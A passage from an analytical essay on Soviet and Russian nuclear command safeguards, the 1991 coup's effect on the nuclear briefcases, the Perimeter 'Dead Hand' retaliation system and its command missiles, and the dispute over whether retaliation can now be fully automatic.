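Most of these safeguards restrain people below the leadership, but *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports one that also restrained the leader. He could issue a launch order and the release codes only after the early-warning system had sent the full "missile attack" signal. According to the chapter, this was probably meant to prevent a launch by mistake.

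This would have made a Soviet first strike impossible, because there would be no signal without an American attack. But according to the chapter, staff at the central command post could generate the signal by hand if both the supreme commander and the defence minister ordered them to. A leader who wanted to strike first would therefore have needed his defence minister to agree and the staff to cooperate.

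If the warning system gave a false alarm convincing enough to produce the signal, it would open the lock just as it frightened the leaders. The lock could also obstruct a justified order if an attacker destroyed the radars before they confirmed the attack. The General Staff would presumably have needed the manual signal then too, although the chapter mentions it only in connection with a first strike.

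Because the signal can be sent by hand, the staff at the command post, rather than the equipment, must prevent a first strike by refusing to act on the word of one man. How well the rule works therefore depends on whether they would obey a supreme commander who told them to skip the defence minister.

The evidence for the rule is thin, because the chapter relies on a handful of publications. Podvig, who edited the chapter, omits the rule from his 2025 description of the launch sequence, in which leaders wait for nuclear explosions before giving the order. Both accounts could be right if the signal makes a launch possible and the explosions persuade the leaders to order it. Even so, he may have omitted the rule because he no longer thought it reliable or important enough.

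### The coup of August 1991

From 18 to 21 August 1991, senior Soviet officials held President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest at his holiday residence in Foros, Crimea. They announced that an Emergency Committee was running the country, with Vice President Gennady Yanaev as its figurehead. Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeniy Lisov, who prosecuted the plotters, later published testimony from the officers responsible for the president's briefcase. Tsypkin, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, translated much of this testimony.

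Nine General Staff officers had gone to Crimea with Gorbachev. They worked in 24-hour shifts of three, in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his house. At 16:32 on 18 August, their equipment showed that they had lost all their normal lines. They could still reach the local government exchange by radio telephone, but the operators there said they had no contact with anyone.

Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, who commanded the shift, testified that General Valentin Varennikov sent for him a few minutes later. Varennikov commanded the ground forces and was one of the plotters. He told Kirillov that the lines were supposed to be off for 24 hours and that the president knew about it. Kirillov kept trying to reach Moscow. Soon the exchange stopped answering, and he found the direct line to Gorbachev was dead too.

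Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, whose division in Moscow enabled the president to command the nuclear forces, learned some time after 17:00 that the president's nuclear link had been lost. Nobody could tell him why, and for about 15 hours the officers responsible for the link treated its loss as an unexplained fault. At 7:45 the next morning, a duty officer told him that a rock slide had cut the cable near Foros. Boldyrev had already heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio and guessed that this explanation was false. Under the rules for retaliating without the leadership, loss of contact was one sign that the leader might be dead, but it was not enough to justify retaliation without nuclear explosions.

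The off-duty officers in Crimea knew even less, because their lodgings had no radio, television or telephone. When their commander, Colonel Vasil'ev, arrived for the change of shift, a KGB border guard told him his pass was no longer valid. The guard then gave the officers a transistor radio, and they learned from it that Gorbachev was supposedly too ill to govern. The General Staff ordered them back to Moscow with the briefcase. The duty crew left the residence by 14:00, and all the officers flew out that evening on the president's plane. By then, the briefcase was useless because its magnetic memory had been wiped.

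The other two briefcases belonged to Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and General Staff chief Mikhail Moiseev, who both supported the coup. Requiring several leaders to agree protects much less when two of them are in the same plot, just as a two-man crew protects less when one officer can persuade the other.

But the plotters did not gain control of the nuclear forces. Tsypkin, citing Yarynich, writes that after Gorbachev's briefcase disappeared, operators in Moscow deactivated the other two, and that Yanaev had no access to Kazbek. Under the succession rules Blair describes, Yanaev should have received a backup briefcase, but there is no evidence that he did. Tsypkin also cites "well-informed sources" for a claim that the commanders of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the navy and the air force agreed to stop the plotters from sending orders to their nuclear units. All three doubted that the coup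 would succeed.

The witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union could still have launched its missiles. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission, said the General Staff could have retaliated without the president, and Blair reached a similar conclusion. Boldyrev may have meant the system of terminals, which his division helped run, while Maslyukov may have meant the codes and equipment at the central command post.

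If Maslyukov was right, the Soviet arsenal could still be fired at a time when no legitimate political leader controlled it. According to the 2001 chapter, a command centre could launch without the supreme commander only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and only if he had given permission beforehand. There is no sign that Gorbachev had given it. Under these rules the General Staff should not have been able to launch, but Maslyukov's claim suggests that they may have been easier to bypass than the chapter implies.

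Tsypkin concludes that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize the nuclear forces, and that the main weakness was political. The KGB controlled the president's telephone lines and cut them. He thinks the officers responsible for the briefcase accepted this because they had inherited decades of fear of the secret police. The testimony supports him on the political weakness, but there is less evidence that the technical barriers would have held. Nobody is known to have attempted a launch, so the coup didn't test the locks. The coup also failed partly because operators switched off the briefcases and senior commanders would not help the plotters. Those officers might have acted differently if the coup had looked more likely to succeed.

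Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had led the resistance to the coup. He broke up the KGB but, as far as Tsypkin could tell in 2004, left the nuclear command system as it was. By 2004, the Federal Protection Service provided the president's bodyguards and ran his telephone lines. It answered only to the president and was separate from the Federal Security Service, the KGB's main successor.

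## How does Perimeter order retaliation after the leadership is lost?

People use the name Dead Hand for both a rule and a communication system. The rule lets a command centre order retaliation without the leaders, but only under three conditions. Cutting Gorbachev's lines in August 1991 met only one of them. The communication system, Perimeter, can send a launch order by command missile when other links fail.

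*Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes the Dead Hand as a general approach to command and Perimeter as one of many ways to send an order. Either can work without the other. A reserve command post acting under the Dead Hand approach could use any surviving cable or radio link, and living leaders could use Perimeter's command missiles if an attack had cut their normal lines. According to RBC's *Что такое система «Мертвая рука»* ("What is the 'Dead Hand' system"), the head of the Strategic Rocket Forces described Perimeter in 2011 as a means of reaching launchers after direct links had failed.

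Many accounts merge the two. Hoffman's obituary of Yarynich in West Hawaii Today uses "Perimeter" for the whole arrangement, including the bunkers and the officers in them, and RBC counts the sensors as part of it. Evidence that engineers tested Perimeter may therefore concern only the missiles, not the rule.

### The three conditions

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2001) gives the fullest version of the rule. Its first condition is that the supreme commander has given the command centre permission in advance, probably early in a conflict and most likely together with the preliminary command. The centre's officers would know whether they had received it. Podvig's 2026 account does not mention a separate permission, and the preliminary command seems to be enough. A leader who wanted to prepare his missiles but keep the decision for himself could do so under the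 2001 version but apparently not under the later one.

The second condition is that equipment in the command network confirms it has lost communication with the supreme commander. It can test only the lines, so it cannot distinguish a dead leader from a living one whose cables have burned.

The third condition is nuclear explosions on home territory. According to the 2001 chapter, the detection system "apparently" includes instruments that record seismic signals and other effects of a nuclear blast. RBC, citing the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, reports that the system looks for strong ionising and electromagnetic radiation together with ground shocks in the same area. Checking for several effects helps to rule out other causes. An earthquake shakes the ground but produces no burst of radiation. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013 produced a flash, a pressure wave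 and a small tremor, but no nuclear radiation.

If all three conditions hold, the command centre can launch missiles with its own authorisation codes. Because the centre must already have working codes, protection against disloyal officers there has to come from the disconnected links and the other people in the chain.

The rule applies to the General Staff's central command post as well as to the reserve posts. If an attack killed the political leader but spared the central post, the officers there could apply it without help from a distant bunker.

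According to West Hawaii Today, Yarynich gave Blair key details of the system in the early 1990s, so Blair is not a fully independent source for these conditions.

### Four cases

The table applies the 2001 version of the rule to a reserve command post.

| Case | Permission given? | Contact with the leadership? | Explosions detected? | Can the post order a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions met | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
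| Leadership alive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the leaders decide |
| Contact lost, no explosion | Yes | No | No | No |
| No permission | No | No | Yes | No |

In the first case, the rule allows the post to launch, but it is unclear whether it also requires the officers to do so. Yarynich visited the deeply buried, spherical concrete bunkers in the early 1980s. According to West Hawaii Today, a handful of duty officers there might have had to decide whether to retaliate. It is also disputed whether a machine could have taken their place.

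In the second case, the leaders can still choose whether to retaliate. According to Thompson's 2009 article in *Wired*, which drew on Yarynich, if links to the General Staff survived and probably 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders.

A broken cable, a power failure or a coup could also cut off communications with the leadership. Perimeter prevents any of these from starting a war by also requiring evidence of a nuclear explosion. But a single explosion in Moscow, from an accidental missile or a terrorist's bomb, could meet both conditions by destroying the leaders' communications and setting off the detectors at the same moment. Unless the system required several explosions, only the lack of permission would then stop a reserve post from launching, which is a strong reason not to give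 permission in peacetime.

In the fourth case, the one an attacker would want, the leaders are killed before they have authorised anyone to act for them. In the worst cases Podvig calculated, leaders in Moscow would have about 10 minutes' warning, which may still be enough to send the preliminary command. But if the warning comes later, or nobody can reach the leaders, the reserve post has no authority.

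Leaders can close this gap by giving permission at the start of a crisis. According to Meduza's *this was russia today* (2025), which summarises an investigation by the Russian outlet Dossier Center, operators activate Perimeter before hostilities begin. Podvig thinks that leaders would normally send the preliminary command only after the warning system had detected an attack. The 2001 chapter allows for both. Early permission is also dangerous because the reserve posts might then hold authority for days or weeks, during which one explosion in the capital could satisfy the other two conditions.

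### The command missile

The government assigned the communication system to the Yuzhnoye design bureau in Dnipropetrovsk, Ukraine, by a decree of 30 August 1974. According to Missilery.info, a reference site on Soviet missiles, officials feared that an enemy could jam the channels that carried orders to the missile forces, and the system's original purpose was to get an order through despite jamming. This account supports Podvig's view of Perimeter as a communication system. It is also consistent with Blair's claim that the designers wanted to prevent paralysis after a sudden strike, because a rocket that can bypass jammed radio links can also bypass destroyed ones.

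Sources disagree about which missile Yuzhnoye adapted. Yuzhnoye's *History* identifies it as the 15A16, an improved version of the MR-UR-100 (known in the West as the SS-17). RBC, again following *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, names the 15A30, a missile from a rival design bureau. Yuzhnoye is almost certainly right, because it built the command missile, and both the 2001 chapter and RussianSpaceWeb's *MR-UR-100 missile* treat that missile as a version of the MR-UR-100. The names are easy to confuse because Yuzhnoye designed the MR-UR-100 to fit silos built for another bureau's UR-100.

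According to Missilery.info, the designers first planned to use the original MR-UR-100, the 15A15, and later switched to the improved version, the 15A16. The dates fit this account, since the government did not order the 15A16 until August 1976, two years after it ordered Perimeter.

After the Perimeter command post received the order, the 15A11 command missile would take off from a hardened silo. Jets of cold compressed gas would steady the nose section to give the radio transmitter the constant orientation it needed. The transmitter would repeat the launch order and authorisation codes as it flew over the missile fields.

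The missile flew unusually high for the distance it covered. In tests it rose to about 4,000 kilometres and landed about 4,500 kilometres from its launch site. At its peak, the transmitter would be above the horizon for any receiver within about 5,800 kilometres of the point directly below it, compared with about 3,400 kilometres from a height of 1,000 kilometres. Climbing so high therefore let one missile transmit to most of the Soviet Union.

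The height also explains the length of the broadcast. A simple orbital calculation, which leaves out the motor's burn and the Earth's rotation, gives a flight of about 48 minutes, near the top of the 2001 chapter's range of 20 to 50 minutes. The range and the trajectory come from different publications, so their agreement makes both more credible.

Nuclear explosions disturb the upper atmosphere and can block some radio signals for minutes at a time. Repeating the order means that a silo that misses the first transmission may receive a later one. A surviving silo missile that receives the order fires without its crew, so this step is automatic even if a living president gave the order.

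### Tests and entry into service

Yuzhnoye launched the first command missile on 26 December 1979, with a dummy transmitter. According to Missilery.info, ten missiles were set aside for the tests, but the commission in charge was satisfied after seven launches, six successful and one partly successful. Engineers fitted extra antennas and new receivers to three types of intercontinental missile, which then took off on orders from a command missile in flight. The rocket forces later made the same changes to all their launchers and command posts.

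Engineers also exposed the equipment to the effects of nuclear explosions, including at the Novaya Zemlya test site in the Arctic. Missilery.info reports that the equipment withstood more than the specifications required. The website gives two dates for the end of flight testing, March 1982 and 1986.

The best-known trial took place in November 1984. In RBC's account, taken from *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, a command missile took off near Polotsk, in Belarus, and transmitted a launch order to a heavy SS-18 missile at the Baikonur range in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 launched, and its warhead hit the target area at Kura, on the Kamchatka peninsula.

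RBC also cites a *New York Times* report that American intelligence detected two long-range missile launches 40 minutes apart. If the first missile followed the same path as in the earlier tests, it would still have been in the air when the second took off, as the Russian account requires. But detecting two launches does not prove that a radio order connected them, and that part of the account depends on Russian sources.

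The trial showed at most that the communication system could launch a missile in peacetime, when no enemy was destroying receivers or jamming the signal. Someone had to order the command missile's launch, so the trial did not test the rule for acting without the leadership.

In 1984, Yarynich received the job of perfecting a "troubled" and partly automatic system, according to his obituary in West Hawaii Today. The obituary gives no details of the trouble, but if the missile had passed its flight tests by 1982, the fault may have been in the equipment that connected it to the command posts.

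Yuzhnoye dates the start of service to January 1985, a year before the Russian defence ministry's date. The earlier date probably refers to the command missiles and the later one to the completion of a larger system. Missilery.info also gives January 1985, but it lists a history of the Yuzhnoye bureau among its sources, so it does not independently confirm the date.

### The mobile successors

Command missiles in silos are vulnerable because an attacker can find the silos and aim at them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six command missiles each have an independent 20 percent chance of surviving. The probability that at least one survives is then about 74 percent. Raising each missile's chance to 40 percent raises that probability to about 95 percent. Putting the missiles on vehicles is one way to improve their chances, since an attacker must first find them.

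According to a note in the 2001 chapter, the Soviet Union later used modified versions of two mobile missiles, the Pioneer (SS-20) and the Topol (SS-25), as command missiles. The Pioneer could not reach the United States, but a command missile only has to fly high over its own country. The Topol version was part of a system called Perimeter-RTs, which was in use when the chapter appeared.

Gorn usually refers to the Pioneer version and Sirena to the Topol version, with Sirena-M as a later modernisation. These names are less well documented than the missiles. Missilery.info calls the successors Barrier and Granit but does not explain how those names relate to the others.

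Arms control probably hastened the changes. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its Pioneer missiles, which would have left Gorn without the missile it was based on. Missilery.info reports that the original silo missiles left service in June 1995 under START I. By then Yuzhnoye was in independent Ukraine, so Moscow had another reason to prefer a Russian-built replacement.

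While the first command missile was still in testing, the government ordered designers to extend the broadcast to submarines, aircraft and their command posts. Podvig writes that later versions could send the launch order to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers as well as to silos.

### The American rocket system

The United States had used the same idea two decades earlier. The Air Force's Emergency Rocket Communications System began in 1963 with small Blue Scout rockets in Nebraska. In 1967 it moved to Minuteman missiles at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. These missiles carried radio transmitters in place of warheads and, after launch, would broadcast a recorded order to bombers, missile crews and command aircraft. The Air Force retired the system in 1991.

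The American system broadcast launch orders to missile crews, who had to check that an order was genuine and then launch the missiles themselves. If the underground crews were dead, officers in a command aircraft could fire Minuteman missiles by radio, but a person still had to act on the order. Perimeter's broadcast could fire a silo missile directly. This made the Soviet design less dependent on surviving crews, but it also removed the last people who might have noticed a mistaken order.

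### Where the chain could fail

The sensors have to survive long enough to report. Those closest to an explosion receive the strongest signal but are the most likely to be destroyed, and the same blast may cut their links to the command post. Spreading the sensors over a wide area reduces this risk, because distant stations can still detect a large explosion through the ground. But if the post loses its sensors before they report, officers who have also lost contact with Moscow may be unable to confirm an attack.

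A more serious error is possible even if the sensors work perfectly. The leaders might survive a small attack, decide not to retaliate and have no way to tell the reserve post. The officers there would have permission, confirmed explosions and dead communication lines, just as if the leaders had been killed. Under the rule, they could retaliate without knowing that the leaders had decided against it.

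The radio link needs a surviving command post, a way to reach the command missiles and at least one missile that launches. Its transmitter must then overcome jamming and atmospheric disturbance, and the receivers must still have working antennas and power. The tests covered several of these steps, but nobody could test them all together under nuclear attack.

Perimeter's broadcast could make it more likely that surviving launchers received an order to fire, but Soviet planners expected to lose most of their mobile launchers. Unlike silo missiles, mobile launchers also need crews to carry out the order.

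Officers at a reserve post need time to be sure that the leadership is out of contact and not just suffering a brief communication failure. If they act too quickly, they risk starting a retaliation that living leaders did not want, but while they wait, more enemy warheads may land on the silos and leave them far fewer missiles to fire.

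## Has retaliation ever been fully automatic?

Soviet engineers designed systems that would retaliate with nobody left to decide, and one of Perimeter's developers says that Russia now has the equipment to retaliate this way. No public evidence shows that Soviet or Russian leaders ever switched such a system on.

There is good evidence that people proposed automatic retaliation, but almost none that anyone relied on it. Even an automatic system needs a leader to activate it, so the dispute is about whether an officer in the reserve command post can still refuse to send the launch order once contact with Moscow is lost. Witnesses often don't make clear whether they are describing a proposal, a piece of equipment or how the system ran in practice.

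### Khrushchev's remark

In 1959 Khrushchev said that "our rockets will fire automatically", according to Beudot's student paper *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which takes the quotation from a 1988 book by Honoré Catudal. The quotation probably comes from a conversation in June 1959 with Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, who reported that Khrushchev threatened him with war over Berlin and said the rockets would fly automatically.

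Beudot accepts that the remark was false at the time but thinks it shows that the leadership wanted automatic retaliation. That is a lot to conclude from one adverb, which in ordinary speech can mean "without hesitation". The remark is better evidence of what Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe than of what his engineers were building. In 1959 the warheads were in storage, launch orders relied on paper packets, and the Strategic Rocket Forces did not exist until December.

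### The design with a timer

Perimeter's planners considered and dropped the earliest automatic design whose mechanism is known. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the supreme commander could activate the system after the first signs of a nuclear attack, starting a "combat algorithm" with a time limit. If the warning turned out to be false, he could order it to stop. If no such order arrived in time, the command missiles would take off and broadcast the launch order.

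The timer would have helped a leader who was unsure whether an alarm was real. He could have started the timer, used the remaining minutes to find out more, and still expected retaliation if he died before learning the answer.

But with the timer, a nuclear war would start if a broken line blocked the order to stop, whereas elsewhere in the Soviet launch system nothing happened when an order was lost. According to the chapter, the planners recognized that they might be unable to stop the algorithm and decided that running the system this way could be dangerous.

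Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leaders start the timer during a false alarm and that the order to stop has a 2 percent chance of failing. If this happens ten times, the chance of starting a war by mistake is about 18 percent. The design as described did not wait for evidence of a nuclear explosion, so a false alarm and a faulty line would have been enough to cause a launch. Under the later rule, which required detected explosions, the same two failures would not lead to a launch.

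According to the chapter, all indications are that Perimeter was never deployed in this form and that people at a central or reserve command post have to order the command missiles to launch. But the chapter suggests that "guaranteed launch" may have been reserved for the specially hardened command centre under Yamantau Mountain in the southern Urals, which was apparently still unfinished in 1997. The phrase could mean automatic launch, or only launch by officers who could act without the leadership.

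Some Russian accounts still describe the timer as part of the working system. In September 2026 the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* wrote that leaders could activate Perimeter in a timer mode and that it would act unless someone switched it off. The newspaper added that an autonomous control system "based on artificial intelligence" decides whether to launch the command missiles, and can act without an order from the defence ministry if it detects a nuclear strike.

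The article is weak evidence even though it appeared in a state newspaper, because it cites no official or document for these claims and takes its news about the system's modernisation from foreign journalists. It also quotes a developer called "Vladimir Yarynin", probably a garbled version of Valery Yarynich. The chapter's account is second-hand too, but it explains why the planners gave up the timer.

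### The Belyakov memorandum

In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the defence industry department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was not getting enough attention. Under the proposal, Soviet leaders would switch the system to automatic mode when nuclear war seemed close and officially tell the adversary that they had done so.

This memorandum is the best evidence that Perimeter did not run automatically when it entered service. Belyakov supported the idea and was writing inside the party's own offices, so he had no reason to complain that it was being neglected if the armed forces had already adopted it. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, agrees that the idea had not been put into practice. But the memorandum only shows the situation in 1985, and officials could have adopted the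 proposal later, although no known document suggests that they did.

Belyakov's plan to notify the adversary addressed an obvious weakness of secret retaliation, which cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. In 1960 the American analyst Herman Kahn explored the idea of a "doomsday machine", a device that would guarantee retaliation against an attacker. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds one but has not yet told anybody, so it deters nobody. The real Soviet Union had the same problem with Perimeter. According to Smith, Thompson found that neither George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, nor James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, had heard of the system.

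An announcement would have worked only if American leaders believed it in the middle of a crisis, with no way to inspect the equipment. They might also have taken it as a sign that Moscow was preparing to fight.

The proposal would also have left the system armed for much longer. Podvig presumes the leaders would have switched it to automatic mode at the start of the crisis by sending the preliminary command, which they would normally send only after detecting an attack. In a two-week crisis, a fault or a single accidental explosion would have had almost 700 times as long to set off the system as during a missile's half-hour flight.

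### What the Soviet witnesses said

Witnesses in the BDM interviews disagreed about whether anyone went further than Belyakov's proposal. One general said that work on an automatic trigger had stopped, while several other witnesses said the trigger was deployed for use in a crisis. Smith, writing in the month the interviews became public, thought they raised the possibility that the Dead Hand needed no human approval. He also noted that some witnesses doubted the system's reliability or questioned whether it had ever been fully deployed.

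The witnesses may have been describing different systems. The general could have meant the timer or another abandoned design, while his colleagues could have meant Perimeter, which leaders would activate in a crisis and whose broadcast fires silo missiles without their crews. Both accounts could then be right, because "automatic trigger" is loose enough to describe either. To decide between them, an interviewer would have had to ask who or what sends the order to the command missiles after contact with the leaders is lost, and Smith does not report an answer.

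### Blair's disclosure and Yarynich's correction

The public first learned of the system on 8 October 1993, from a *New York Times* article by Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer. Blair wrote that the system allowed thousands of warheads to be "launched automatically" if the top commanders were dead or unable to act.

He explained the system by describing its test in November 1984. The General Staff, using a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles and allowed the station to act by itself. Equipment there could detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. It would then assemble a launch order and send it through a buried low-frequency antenna to command missiles up to 600 miles away, which would record the order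 and launch automatically.

The "fail deadly" message closely resembles what Podvig calls the preliminary command. Blair's version of the test differs from later Russian accounts in one respect. He says the command missile was an SS-20 fired from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, while they say it was a silo missile fired from Belarus. The test could not show whether the equipment would have composed the order by itself in a war. There was no nuclear explosion to detect, so somebody must have simulated one or sent the order directly.

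Blair's description of the human role is ambiguous. He wrote that only a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. If a launch required one of those procedures, the team could have prevented the launch by doing nothing. He did not explain in the article what the procedures were or whether the officers had any choice.

Yarynich, who was Blair's source according to Khodorkovsky, later added that the command missiles and the silo missiles that received their signal could work without people, but that officers in a protected command post made the final decision. He told Thompson (2009) that before 1985 the Soviet Union had designed several systems that could retaliate with no human involvement, and that the high command had rejected all of them. If there were explosions and all communications were broken, he said, the people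 in the bunker "can—I would like to underline can—launch". He evidently meant that they were allowed to fire but not required to.

ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, which summarises Thompson's findings, suggests that those officers had little left to decide, because the system would determine that it was time to retaliate and they would carry out the retaliation.

Yarynich's correction deserves more weight than the original claim because Blair used his information. It also fits the Belyakov memorandum and the chapter's account of the abandoned timer. But Yarynich had helped to build Perimeter and defended it in public, so he had a reason to emphasise its human safeguard. Little independent evidence exists of what the officers in the bunker were told to do.

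### Object 1335

On 26 September 2026, the *Sunday Times*, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group founded by Khodorkovsky, published new evidence from a joint investigation of a command post under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. The Russian military calls the site Object 1335, or Grot ("grotto").

According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), its reporters collected more than two million procurement documents from a public database during 2024. The Russian authorities kept trying to restrict access, so the reporters used scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. They also studied satellite images and photographs that soldiers had posted online, and interviewed former soldiers from the base and a Russian major general.

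The documents describe a very large building project that began in earnest in 2018. Many of the figures appear in The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) and in reporting by the Ukrainian outlet TSN.

| Item | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | About 20,000 tonnes, or 22,000 in another count | The Insider; TSN |
| Cement | 56,000 tonnes | TSN |
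| Electric cable, 2018–2024 | More than 600 km | Danwatch |
| Electric cable, 2020 alone | 361.4 km | The Insider |
| Ventilation units, 2020 | 160 | The Insider |
| Underground chambers | At least 24 | The Insider |
| Distance between main and emergency exits | About 2.5 km | The Insider |

The military also bought drilling machines, earthquake-resistant air conditioning, and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination. These purchases are strong evidence that people would work inside the mountain during a nuclear war, but they don't show whether those people would make the decision to launch.

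The site is much older than the recent work. The Dossier Center found a poster with a history of the unit that runs the site, and Podvig published a translation. Between 1975 and 1980, engineers proposed a command post with "absolute" protection. In 1981 planners designated Grot as a backup central command post for the Strategic Rocket Forces, and measurements confirmed that the rock was unusually transparent to radio waves. The transparency mattered because a surface antenna would probably not survive an attack, while a buried one has to transmit through the mountain. Construction began in 1982 and, according to the poster, continues today.

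iDNES.cz's *Objekt 1335. Rusové obnovili bunkr soudného dne* reports that some experts think the defence ministry deliberately published the tenders so that the West would notice the work. This is hard to reconcile with the authorities' repeated attempts to restrict the database. Vladimir Putin's public remark in November 2020 is a better example of signalling. According to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV, he mentioned the creation of an "absolutely protected" command post for the strategic nuclear forces, almost the same phrase as on the poster.

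### Khalin's two modes

The claim that retaliation can now be automatic comes mainly from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the Soviet Perimeter system. According to TSN's summary of the investigation, a secret 2005 decree ordered a new top-level control unit for the system, and Khalin led the work. The unit passed its tests by 2010 and then went to Object 1335.

According to The Insider, Khalin wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation system at the site on experimental combat duty. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had begun full combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". In an article for *Veteran Missileman*, a newspaper for former rocket officers, he wrote that the system could work "both in automated and in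 automatic mode" (Podvig's translation).

Writers often use these two words loosely, but Khalin contrasted them in a single sentence, so he must have meant different things by them. He also knew the equipment first-hand. The new unit can therefore probably complete some step that used to need a person. Khodorkovsky takes that step to be the decision of the officer in the command post.

Khalin claimed only that the automatic mode was technically possible. He did not say that anyone had used it on combat duty, and even then the leadership would have to activate it first. He may also have exaggerated the achievements of a project he had led, or been happy to alarm foreign readers.

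| Arrangement | What would trigger the launch order | Could someone in the command post refuse? | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer design | No order to stop within the time limit | No | Planners rejected it |
| Proposal Belyakov supported | Presumably signs of an attack | No | Neglected in 1985 |
| Perimeter as Yarynich described it | Explosions and loss of contact, then an officer's decision | Yes | In service from the mid-1980s |
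| Khalin's automatic mode | Presumably the same conditions, with no officer's decision | No | Khalin says it is possible; nobody has shown that it was used |

### Reactivated, or never switched off?

Danwatch presented the building work as the revival of a dormant system. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist in nuclear arms control, saw the documents and agreed. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, a Romanian version of the Danwatch article, reports that he thought the simplest explanation was that Russia was putting the Dead Hand back into operation. He reasoned that the site was known to be the system's headquarters, so a massive renovation suggested that it would resume its original function. Lewis said that his own contacts inside and outside Russia had confirmed the suspicion. Andy Weber, a former senior Pentagon official, also agreed and attributed the work to Putin's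 fear of a decapitation strike.

Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence studies at Norway's military staff college, thought Russia had modernised Perimeter but saw the construction mainly as protection against American bunker-busting bombs like those used against Iran.

Podvig rejected the idea of a reactivation. "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider. In a longer reply on 30 September, he agreed that Russia had completed a major upgrade but saw no sign that the site's function or the principles of Russian nuclear command had changed. He considered building a command post that can survive an attack normal, not evidence of paranoia. Object 1335 is only one of several reserve command posts, some of them in aircraft.

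Podvig has the better case on this point. The unit's history describes continuous development at the site, and Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise the system and keep it on alert. The head of the rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty, seven years before the large purchases began. Andreyev's date of 2023 does not necessarily mean that the system was off before then, because new equipment can begin combat duty while older equipment is still working.

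The argument over reactivation also diverts attention from Khalin's more important claim that the system no longer needs an officer's decision. That claim could be true even if Lewis is wrong that the system had been dormant. In the article that quotes Lewis, soldiers in the bunker would trigger a retaliatory strike, so even the reporting behind the headlines about a reactivated Dead Hand does not establish that a machine would do it.

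### Podvig in 2006 and 2026

Part of Podvig's reply seems to contradict his earlier work. According to The Insider, he wrote in 2006 that the Soviet Union had never built an automatic doomsday machine and that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". In 2026 he wrote that the automatic mode Khalin described was not entirely new, because it had "existed back in the 1980s as well".

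His accounts differ partly because they describe different things. In 2006 he was writing about Perimeter as a communication system, which does not respond automatically if it waits for someone to give it an order. In 2026 he was discussing the command post that would issue the order. The communication system could still be connected to equipment that decides whether to issue one.

In 2026 he argued that the rule for the command post makes automatic operation possible "in principle". After the preliminary command, the post needs only confirmation of the attack, and a circuit could respond to that confirmation as easily as a person could. He still cites the Soviet document from 1985 as proof that the armed forces did not run the system this way at the time, so his two accounts agree on how it was actually used.

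They are harder to reconcile on whether the equipment existed. If the Soviet Union never built an automatic system, it is unclear how the capability could have "existed" in the 1980s. Engineers might have added it after 1985, or Podvig might mean that the existing equipment needed only one more connection. He gives no document or witness for the stronger statement, so the safer conclusion is that Soviet engineers could probably have made the command post automatic, not that they had installed a working automatic mode.

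### Does it matter who turns the last key?

Podvig also doubts that it matters much whether the command post sends a launch order automatically or through an operator. Once a rule has fixed when the post should send the order, he asks, "does it really matter how the key is turned?" An operator deep in a mountain could turn it after seeing a red light on a panel, or the signal that triggers the light could turn it directly. He thinks the greater danger comes earlier, when machines help assess whether an attack has begun.

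The way the armed forces trained their crews gives some support to the idea that retaliation was automatic in practice. Beudot cites Hoffman's view that officers in the command post, "if well drilled, would naturally push the button" once the conditions were met. If every crew did so every time, a fully automatic system would produce the same result.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an officer refuses to launch 20 percent of the time and has no information except the red light. He cannot tell a real attack from a mistaken signal, so he stops 20 percent of mistaken launches and 20 percent of real retaliation. A circuit that withheld the order at random one time in five would have the same effect. But if he can also hear foreign radio stations or reach another command post, he might stop 80 percent of mistaken launches and only 10 percent of real retaliation. Podvig's argument is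 strongest when the officer knows only what the panel shows.

Nobody outside the system knows how much information such an officer would have. He would at least remember how the crisis had developed before he lost contact, and he might have colleagues to argue with. He could also wait, since the light would not force him to act within seconds. Beudot, again following Hoffman, writes that many officers in exercises tried to call headquarters to confirm a launch order. An officer in a reserve post could not do this, because he would be considering a launch only after headquarters had stopped answering.

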